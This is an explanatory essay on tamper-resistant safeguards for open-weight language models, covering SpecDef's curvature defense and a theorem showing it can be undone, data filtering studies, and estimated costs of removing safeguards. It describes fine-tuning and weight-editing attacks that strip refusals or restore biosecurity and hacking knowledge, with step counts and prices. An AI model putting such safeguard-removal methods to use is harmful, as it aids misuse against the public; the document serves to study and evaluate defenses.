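TAR's developers measured how long their model resisted fine-tuning but had no formula to predict it. Optimization theory, a branch of mathematics, has formulas that predict how many steps a training procedure needs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build SpecDef, a defense that makes a model extremely hard to train further. The paper also proves that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it, though doing so makes the model larger.

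### How curvature limits each training step

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. Training measures the slope at the current position and takes a step downhill. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes with position. In a wide, gentle bowl, the measured slope stays roughly right over a long distance, so training can take long steps. A long step in a narrow, sharply curved valley overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the opposite side.

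The curvature constant L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change. In a one-dimensional bowl with loss Lx²/2, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηL, where the learning rate η scales the steps. If L is 1 and η is 0.1, the distance shrinks by 10 percent per step. Raising L to 100 makes the factor −9, so each step lands on the other side of the bowl, nine times farther from the bottom. Training in this bowl diverges whenever η is greater than 2/L.

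One sharply curved direction can slow down all the others, because plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for all of a language model's billions of directions. Suppose the curvature L is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The first direction requires a learning rate below 0.02. At 0.01, the distance in the second direction shrinks by 1 percent per step, so halving it takes 69 steps.

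### Two bounds on the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues state two bounds on k, the number of training steps. Here θ₀ denotes the released weights, θ* the weights the attacker aims for, and ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ the distance between them.

The first applies to gradient descent on any loss whose slope changes at a rate of at most L. To reach a point where the slope is no greater than ε, the number of steps is

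k ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε².

The second applies to convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, and to Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent. To bring the loss within ε of its minimum, the number of steps is

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1.

With a distance of 1, an ε of 0.1 and an L of 10, the first formula gives 10,000 steps and the second about 13. These counts are not comparable, since ε is a slope in the first formula and a loss in the second. Doubling L to 20 raises the first count fourfold, to 40,000, because the formula squares L. The second rises only about 1.4-fold, to 19, because its formula takes the square root of L. To make an attack a thousand times longer, a developer would have to raise L about 32-fold under the first formula and a millionfold under the second.

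The "≥" signs give a number of steps that is certain to be enough for an attacker, who might need far fewer. The derivation shows that the lowest slope reached after k steps is at most L‖θ₀ − θ*‖/√k, and then solves for k. Nesterov's method is the best possible for the hardest losses of its type, but a particular model may not be one of the hard cases. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a paper mainly about a different theorem, that a guarantee of resistance needs the opposite kind of bound, one that limits the progress an attacker can make at any stage of training.

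Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to prove a limit on how fast an attacker can retrain a model. They show that slow training requires a high condition number, which is the loss's largest curvature divided by its smallest, but that a high condition number isn't enough. Their lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss also depends on the slope at every step of the attack. If the loss on harmful examples falls steeply near the released weights, an attacker can make quick progress whatever the condition number. Their defense, BECON, therefore raises the condition number and also flattens the loss on harmful examples around the released weights. The proof assumes a loss that curves upward in every direction, and a language model's loss generally doesn't. The developer can also shape the loss only near where the attack starts, while the bound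 depends on slopes throughout the attack.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A developer who wants to slow training down could also try to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ or to place the released weights in a trap, a high-loss valley with no downhill path out. Rosati and colleagues reject both options, which leaves L as the quantity to change. Pretraining already puts the weights close to the goal of fine-tuning, and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. Traps appear to be rare in large networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and some training methods can escape them.

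A defender can raise L without changing what the model does because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged when both are 1, and also when a is 1,000 and b is 0.001. But in the second version, a small change to b moves the output a thousand times as far, and for a squared-error loss the curvature in that direction is a million times greater. A learning rate that suited the first version would make training diverge in the second.

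In a real network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values measure by how much. Rosati and colleagues proved that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix times factors that depend on the surrounding layers. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number α, such as 10,000, and makes compensating changes to keep the outputs the same. It runs once, before release, and took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Even an α of one billion changed scores on general benchmarks by at most about a point.

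A large enough α can stop training as well as slow it. Because computers store weights with limited precision, many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about one millionth. If the curvature is so high that only smaller rates are stable, training either diverges or does nothing, whatever the rate.

### Results against an attacker who does not adapt

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defenses, most of them applied to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model at several speeds to restore restricted knowledge of biology and counted the steps until it scored above 60 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The table gives averages over three runs at the slowest and fastest speeds. The researchers added SpecDef to ELM, a method for making a model unlearn a subject.

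| Model | Slowest speed | Fastest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, undefended | 93 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 120 steps | 20 steps |
| RepNoise | still at 47 percent after 510 steps | 33 steps |
| TAR | still at 31 percent after 510 steps | 66 steps |
| ELM with SpecDef (α = 10,000) | model broke down within 10 steps | model broke down within 10 steps |

At the fastest speed, nine of the ten earlier defenses failed after 20 to 66 steps on average. The tenth, a model whose developers had filtered its training data, lasted 126. One of the failures was RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop. TAR looks durable at the slowest speed and weak at the fastest, so a claim that a defense survives 500 steps is hard to interpret without the speed of the attack. Differences in speed may explain part of the gap between developers' figures and those of outside testers.

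All runs with SpecDef diverged, which Rosati and colleagues define as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The resulting models scored about 20 percent, worse than guessing. Three curvature-aware training methods also failed to get around the defense, although it needed an α of 100,000 to make every run diverge with the most effective of them.

The multiplier, α, has to be large. On a test of harmful compliance, the undefended model took 293 steps to become harmful at the slowest speed, but with an α of 1,000 it took an average of 33. Higher curvature comes with larger slopes, so a small increase can speed up an attack instead of stopping it. An α of 10,000 stopped the attacks in the biology tests, but some attacks on the model's refusals still ended with high harmfulness scores. At one million, those attacks failed too. A developer would have to find the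 right value for each model by experiment.

### Preventing accidents and resisting adversaries

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, with no adversary, from a security regime, in which someone with skill and money is trying to undo the defense. They recommend methods like SpecDef only for the safety regime, where resistance to training would stop a business from accidentally weakening a model's refusals.

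It would do so, but SpecDef blocks all training, harmless or not. The business would end up with a broken model or an unchanged one instead of a safely customized one. This is a serious drawback because many people download open weights to fine-tune them. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that later methods could tie the extra curvature to particular kinds of data. BECON is an attempt at this, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it largely preserves a model's ability to learn harmless tasks.

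### The limiting theorem

For the security regime, the paper proves that an informed attacker can restore fast training by increasing the model's size linearly. In theory, the necessary increase depends on the logarithm of the multiplier α, so raising α from one million to one billion would make that increase only about half again as large.

The experiments broadly agree with the theorem. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million weights, which by itself more than doubled the model's size. Undoing it required enlarging the model again, by a factor of about 4 when α was 100,000, 6 at one million and 10 at ten million. The size grew faster than the logarithm predicts because moderate curvature left in many layers compounds. Even so, at the highest setting a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which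 fits on a good home graphics card.

On the cost test, SpecDef's R could be above one, because applying the defense takes seconds and the attacker may well spend more on computing than the developer did. But both amounts are tiny for a small model, and the developer's side of the ratio should also include the lost ability to fine-tune. For a model that already fills a rack of data-center hardware, a tenfold increase in size would be a serious obstacle to an amateur. Rosati and colleagues think it would not stop a state developing weapons. They tested SpecDef on language models of up to 20 billion weights. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had demonstrated mathematically verifiable safety limits at the scale of frontier models.

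Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented an early version of the defense at a workshop in 2025, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. Within a year, they published how to defeat it.

### How much the theorem rules out

This result is structural in the sense defined at the start because it applies to every defense of a certain kind, including ones that nobody has built, such as a cleverer variant of SpecDef. The class is broad because, as Rosati and colleagues show under common assumptions about neural networks (inputs are limited in size, and only the weight matrices can amplify signals without limit), changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature indefinitely without changing the outputs.

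They also make a broader claim than the theorem, that the attack applies to any method that tries to maximize the time harmful training takes. This claim is less certain because it depends on dismissing traps and distance, based on evidence that such approaches are impractical or have failed. A future method might avoid those problems. The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards that work by means other than slowing down training. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware that checks what it is running, and at forms of encryption that let someone use a program without reading it.

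The assumption that the attacker knows the defense is reasonable for published weights, since anyone can inspect them. A less capable attacker who only runs standard fine-tuning software would still fail, at least until somebody shares a copy with the defense undone. The step bounds also don't protect against direct edits to the weights, such as those that removed GLM-5.3's refusals.

### The precedent of program obfuscation

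Cryptographers have had a comparable result since 2001. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) examined a demanding form of this goal, called a virtual black box, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of their 2001 paper. This standard requires that anything people can efficiently work out from the rewritten code, they can also efficiently work out just from running the program and seeing its answers.

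No obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Assuming that basic cryptography is possible, Barak and colleagues constructed programs that give away their entire source code to anyone who holds a working version, however scrambled, but reveal practically nothing to someone who can only send them inputs. The trick is to build a program that discloses its secret when it receives a working copy of itself as input, which only a person who has the code can provide. (Cohen's virus proof also turns a program on itself.)

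Barak and colleagues called their counterexample somewhat contrived and said that the result did not rule out every meaningful kind of obfuscation. They proposed weaker definitions, and the field moved in that direction. According to *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016), researchers later proved obfuscation possible for some limited types of function and found a convincing candidate for a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation. This requires only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Progress toward practical use has been slow. In June 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, conceded that a secure and usable version was still out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

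Both theorems rule out a general method. Barak and colleagues showed that some programs defeat every obfuscator, but a particular useful program may not be one of them. Rosati and colleagues showed that one way of protecting a model fails for every network that meets their assumptions, so choosing a different model won't help, and a developer needs a defense that works on another principle.

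## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering works differently because it happens before the model has learned anything. The developer removes dangerous material from the text collection and trains the model on the rest.

Ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals because the model already knew the answers. If filtering kept a model from learning a subject, neither ten examples nor a direct edit can bring out that knowledge. The attacker has to obtain the missing material and teach it to the model, so getting around the safeguard takes data as well as computing.

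### How Deep Ignorance removed a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on data that excluded biology relevant to biological weapons. They first posted their results in August 2025. They measured what the models knew with the biosecurity questions from WMDP, which Tamirisa and colleagues had also used for TAR.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from scientific papers on the subject. About 92 percent of the documents passed this stage and went straight into the training data. A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then assessed the rest by their content. It would keep a notice asking people to cover their coughs, for example, even though the notice contains the word "pathogens". Running the classifier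 took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

For two models, the researchers filtered most of the training text with the blocklist alone, dropping everything it caught. Training ended with a shorter phase on higher-quality text, which they filtered with the blocklist alone for one model and with both stages for the other. A third model trained on unfiltered text throughout. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.

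Casper and colleagues point out that the filter removed many harmless documents, but this did little visible damage. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on four general benchmarks, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss of ability outside biology, in contrast to the damage TAR did. On the biosecurity questions, the filtered models scored no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when the subject comes up, produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did.

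To check whether the knowledge was missing or only hidden, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated, harmless text. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly recovered much of the knowledge they had apparently lost, as the RepNoise model had in Qi and colleagues' tests. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that filtering differs in kind from the other defenses, because unrelated text can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain.

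The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defenses. In a summary posted at the time, O'Brien (2026) wrote that the scores could rise under this training but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Casper therefore overstated the result in a University of Oxford press release by saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

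The experiment was also small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the biosecurity questions correctly, and none of the models had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A frontier model would learn far more about biosecurity from unfiltered text, so its developer would have more to remove.

### What 10,000 steps cost

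O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues reported to estimate that one full attack took about ten hours on a single high-end processor, which would cost around $50 to rent. They conclude that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100.

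This estimate assumes that 10,000 steps are enough to restore the lost knowledge, but according to O'Brien's summary, the models remained well below the unfiltered one. Full recovery would therefore probably cost more, though even an attack ten times as long would cost only about $500.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable training material, and O'Brien and colleagues think that data may be the real bottleneck. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000, so they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time to get good material. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in because it takes rarer expertise. They add that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

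Who is ahead on the cost test depends on the price of data. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter on 80 processors for about a day and a half. That comes to roughly $12,000 at the hourly rate of $4 per processor that Maiwald and colleagues assume for that type. If the attacker pays only $50 for computing, R is about 0.004. If the attacker also has to spend $50,000 on data, R is about 4, and filtering is one of the few safeguards that cost more to undo than to build. However, only the first attacker has to pay for the data, since others can copy the dataset or the retrained model.

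### Protein models of five sizes

Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, say filtering has been these developers' preferred safeguard. In a study published in October 2026, they tested how well it holds up by training models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the available proteins and some without viral proteins.

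Filtering made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, and the effect grew with each increase in model size. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. For predicting the effects of mutations, filtering made a clear difference only in the two largest models. The researchers scored these predictions by how closely their ranking matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap on viral proteins widened because the unfiltered models improved more with size. Their score rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23.

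Removing more data helped, with diminishing returns. In the model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but the gap to the unfiltered model was only about 1.6 times as large.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the computing this took in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The dollar figures for the smaller models use the researchers' rate for the largest model.

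| Weights | Filling in hidden parts | The same, in dollars | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | about $1–1.50 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | about $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 |

Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they also started further behind, which outweighed the faster learning. The researchers had expected the faster learning to reduce the amount of data needed. For filling in hidden parts, the cost of undoing the filter rose at least 32-fold as model size rose 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights. If that continued, it could become a real expense for much larger models (a later section takes up such projections), but up to 3 billion weights it never exceeded $79. Fine-tuning also made the models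 slightly worse at other proteins, but the loss was tiny compared with the gain on viral ones.

The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. They also left out the cost of finding and preparing the data. This is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public, so what was the attacker's largest expense in the Deep Ignorance case is close to zero here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may have to control who gets the models, or somebody may have to control access to the data.

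### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

As an alternative to filtering, some researchers confine what a model learns about a dangerous subject to a small part of its weights during pretraining, and delete that part before release. The developer then has two models and can offer the complete one only to trusted users.

Another method keeps the filter and adds training against the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi tested this in November 2026 on models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to raise the model's error on medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker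 needed to bring that error down to the level of an unfiltered model.

| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

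The timing of the suppression seems to matter. When Glarou and Jaggi instead suppressed medicine after pretraining, using an established method and the same amount of medical text, the attacker needed at most 1.5 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining did little harm to general ability, but it did more harm in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

However, a model's apparent lack of knowledge at release can be misleading. In one variant, ordinary and suppressing steps shared the running averages that training software uses to set the size of each step. Models trained this way seemed to have far less medical knowledge at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

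The 20-fold increase is large, but it starts from a very small number. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 percent of what the largest model saw in pretraining. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, suppression raised the computing cost of a successful attack from about a fifth of a cent to about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi say that every method they tested fails on a small budget. The result is interesting because the ratio grew with model size, although they used a gentler setting for the largest model and stopped at 1 billion weights.

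Filtering alone did not get harder to undo in the same way. The number of tokens needed fell slightly as Glarou and Jaggi's medical models grew, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more, possibly because Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more pretraining text while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. The compute needed still rose with size in both studies, because each token takes more computation on a larger model. But it rose more slowly than model size in the medical models and faster in the protein models, so it is too early to say that reversing a filter will take a lot of compute on large models.

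The medical models also recovered with far less text than the Deep Ignorance models, which had not caught up after 305 million tokens. But Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well a model predicts medical text, which a model can probably improve at quickly by picking up the field's vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions, which takes particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi continued their attacks on the two largest models and tested those models on medical questions, the ones trained with suppression still did worse than those with filtering alone. An attacker who wants working knowledge may therefore need much more material than the token counts in the table suggest.

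### Why missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a model with no information about a subject does not necessarily take a long time to learn it. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If the mutual information between a model's weights and the removed documents is zero, studying the weights reveals nothing about those documents.

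Their counterexample is a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either −1 or 1, the model's output is a times x, and the dangerous task is to return x itself. The developer releases the model with a set to 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The loss on the dangerous task is (a − 1)²/2, and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model then performs the task perfectly.

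This model lacked knowledge of the task, but its structure already suited it. Any guarantee based only on how little information a release contains must also hold for this model, so no such guarantee can exceed one step of resistance. Similarly, a language model that has learned general biology may have much of what it needs to learn the removed documents quickly, even if it has seen none of them.

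Rosati and colleagues also showed that models with the same amount of information can differ in how long they take to recover. In another of their examples, a model trains on one harmful item and many safe ones. The earlier the harmful item comes, the more the later items weaken its effect and the longer recovery takes, even though the item can still be read exactly from the finished weights.

The researchers then tested the published Deep Ignorance models. They made an equivalent version of both the filtered and the unfiltered model, with different weights but the same outputs. They trained all four models for 293 steps, three times each. The table gives average accuracy at the end and the median number of steps to reach 60 percent accuracy on the training examples.

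| Model | Training examples | New examples | Steps to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9 percent | 60.0 percent | 125 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5 percent | 45.3 percent | 150 |
| Filtered, equivalent version | 69.3 percent | 54.0 percent | 125 |
| Unfiltered, equivalent version | 61.5 percent | 42.7 percent | 225 |

As published, the filtered model learned the training examples more slowly than the unfiltered one. But the equivalent version of the filtered model learned them as fast as the published unfiltered model, and the equivalent version of the unfiltered model learned them more slowly than the published filtered model. Rosati and colleagues take this to mean that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

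The results on new examples are less clear, but they matter more to an attacker who wants knowledge that carries over to new questions. On these, the filtered model's disadvantage shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6, and with three runs per model the remaining gap could be chance. The researchers also tested only one number of training steps, far fewer than the 10,000 in the original study. They are more cautious in their discussion than in their reading of the experiment. In the discussion, they present the theorem as a limit on what missing information can guarantee by itself, and accept that filtering may still slow an attack.

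The theorem, like the one by Barak and colleagues on obfuscation, uses a single counterexample to rule out a general guarantee. A particular filtered model may still be slow to retrain, but its developer would need evidence beyond what was left out of the training data. The experiment is more directly relevant to existing models because it shows that a measured delay can depend on the form in which the developer happened to publish the weights.

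### Information supplied at the time of use

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on a scientific abstract, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because that method works wherever the information comes from. But none of the defenses they tested stopped an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the text.

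In 2025, the researchers did not consider this a serious weakness. They argued that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. O'Brien rejected that argument in the fall of 2026, writing that it reflected the chatbots of the time. He gave himself as a counterexample, since he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a capable agent with the right papers could help someone who already understands them.

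O'Brien now calls filtering alone "insufficient" for open-weight models and worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave too optimistic a picture. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve. In his view, a robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when a user provides the material. Nobody yet knows how to build one, and he expects it to require scientific advances rather than scaling up existing methods.

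A capable model might also work out missing knowledge by itself. A commenter on O'Brien's 2025 summary suggested that a model trained without any text about bombs could still work out how to make one from general physics and chemistry, and that preventing this would mean removing those subjects or weakening the model's reasoning. Casper and colleagues likewise list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. In the protein study, larger models did not make up for the missing viral proteins by generalizing from other proteins, which is somewhat reassuring. But those models predict sequences and do not reason step by step, so the result is weak evidence about models that do.

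### Skills that are hard to separate

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. A general tendency, such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can learn it from almost any text. In two earlier studies, other researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. Both groups speculated that a model may need to have seen bad behavior to avoid it.

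Narrow subjects can also be difficult to filter out. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some narrower scientific topics. It was also ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They say it is hard to tell why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering.

Filtering is particularly poorly suited to cybersecurity. Defenders and intruders both need to find flaws, which takes a general understanding of code. A developer could remove every document about attacks and still train a model that understands programs well enough to find their flaws. Removing the programming text too would destroy much of the model's commercial value. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

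In the fall of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering the training data of a frontier model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks it used to develop the model, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to publish weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still outperformed its predecessor.

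O'Brien called these results "pretty weak", and the way Moonshot built the model may partly explain them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Unless Moonshot also filtered K3's pretraining data, the new model started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. The 9.5-point difference would then measure only the effect of leaving cyber data out of the later training.

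## What breaking costs, who pays, and what they gain

The attacks in the preceding sections cost from a fraction of a cent to about $4,400 in computing. Whether that is cheap depends on who pays, how often they pay, and what they get.

### Who pays, and how often

A developer spends staff time and computing on a weight-level safeguard before release, and the work delays the release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work even though, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model had already outscored Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. The delay gave competitors time to catch up.

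This spending doesn't rise with the number of downloads, because one round of filtering or refusal training protects every copy against every attacker. Suppose a developer spends $1 million (an invented figure) on safeguards for a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. Spread over the first month's downloads alone, that is about 33 cents each. The total loss of quality does rise with downloads, because it affects every user. People who download a model weakened by its own defense, such as the TAR version of Llama 3, get worse answers for as long as they use it, and those who download a model with SpecDef can't fine-tune it.

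The attacker also pays once. Removing a safeguard takes computing, skill and sometimes data, and the result is a file that anyone can copy. If removal costs B dollars and n people use the altered model, the average cost per user is

B/n + d,

where d is what it costs a user to find, download and run the model. Vonk gives about $1,200 as the price of altering GLM-5.3 for a team with practice. Divided among a thousand users, that is $1.20 each, and among 100,000 it is about a cent. In practice most users contribute nothing to B, because whoever removed the safeguard has already paid for it and gives the file away.

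CAPTCHAs add a cost to every account a spammer creates, even though human solvers defeat them every time. At $1 per thousand answers, $1,200 buys 1.2 million answers, and the spammer has to pay again for more. Altering GLM-5.3 also costs $1,200, but nobody has to do it again for that model.

Running the model still costs money. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares prices for one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised rates, an attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it cost roughly $85. If GLM-5.3 costs about as much to run as GLM-5.2, an attacker who makes more than 26 attempts would spend more on running the altered model than it cost to remove its refusals.

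In the first section's example, a safeguard that costs $100,000 to break shuts out everyone with less money, but only until someone who has $100,000 breaks it and publishes the result. After that, the cost test's ratio R describes only what the first attacker paid. A safeguard's strength against people with little money therefore depends on the richest person willing to publish the result.

People who remove refusals often share the altered models, as the thousands on Hugging Face show. They gain attention or customers, and few fear the police. Someone who had restored a model's knowledge of biological weapons would have more reason to keep quiet. A state would want to keep the advantage to itself, and a terrorist group would want to avoid investigators' attention. People who break safeguards against the worst uses may therefore share their work less often than people who remove ordinary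 refusals, but this is a guess about how people would behave, and a single exception would disprove it.

### A ceiling that keeps falling

The most an attacker would pay to undo a safeguard is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, as the essay on biological risk that describes tamper resistance as a moving target points out. The real limit is probably lower, because training from scratch means processing huge amounts of text unrelated to weapons, while fine-tuning may need only the relevant part.

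The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is lower still for most attackers, because they can use somebody else's model. Protecting a model well makes its abilities harder to obtain only until another developer publishes a comparable model with weaker protection. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Several companies publish models at that level, so an attacker can choose the least protected one.

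Training is also getting cheaper. The essay uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much hardware performance each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level about 4.2-fold a year.

The essay's example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights that was trained on DNA from more than 128,000 species at an estimated cost of $10 million. With hardware progress alone, the cost of training an equivalent model would take nearly 14 years to fall below $100,000. At the combined rate, it would fall below $100,000 in a little over three years and below $10,000 in less than five. An attacker with $10,000 could then get around even a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 by training an equivalent model.

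To keep an attacker with a fixed budget out for t years while costs fall by a factor of r each year, breaking the safeguard must today cost at least

budget × rᵗ.

In three years, a $10,000 budget would cover an attack that costs about $27,000 today if costs fall 1.4-fold a year (1.4³ ≈ 2.7), or about $740,000 today if they fall 4.2-fold a year (4.2³ ≈ 74).

The higher rate probably overstates how fast the cost of removal will fall. A published model keeps its size, so one training step on it takes as many operations in 2029 as in 2026. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, but the algorithmic estimate measures how efficiently developers train new models. Those gains lower the ceiling, but they may not carry over to fine-tuning an old model. $27,000 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast, although attackers' own methods can also improve in ways that neither rate captures.

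Data filtering, the most resistant safeguard so far, falls well short of that minimum. The essay estimates that undoing it in the Deep Ignorance model, which has about 7 billion weights, costs roughly $200 in computing. The $50 estimate by Maiwald and colleagues covers one fine-tuning run. The difference may be because O'Brien and colleagues reported the computing time for four runs, which would cost about $170 in total at the same hourly rate. Neither the $200 nor the $50 estimate includes the cost of obtaining the data.

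### How resistance would have to grow with model size

Much larger models may cost more to attack. The essay describes this with a power law,

C = C₀ (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C is the circumvention cost for a model with N weights, and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights. The exponent k says how quickly the cost grows. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much.

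Rearranging gives k = log(C/C₀) / log(N/N₀). Starting from the essay's $200 at 7 billion weights, a cost of $27,000 is a 135-fold increase. That requires a k of about 2.1 (log 135 / log 10) if the model is ten times as large, or about 1.1 if it is a hundred times as large.

| Yearly fall in costs | Cost to break needed today | k needed at 70 billion weights | k needed at 700 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
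| 1.4-fold | about $27,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 4.2-fold | about $740,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

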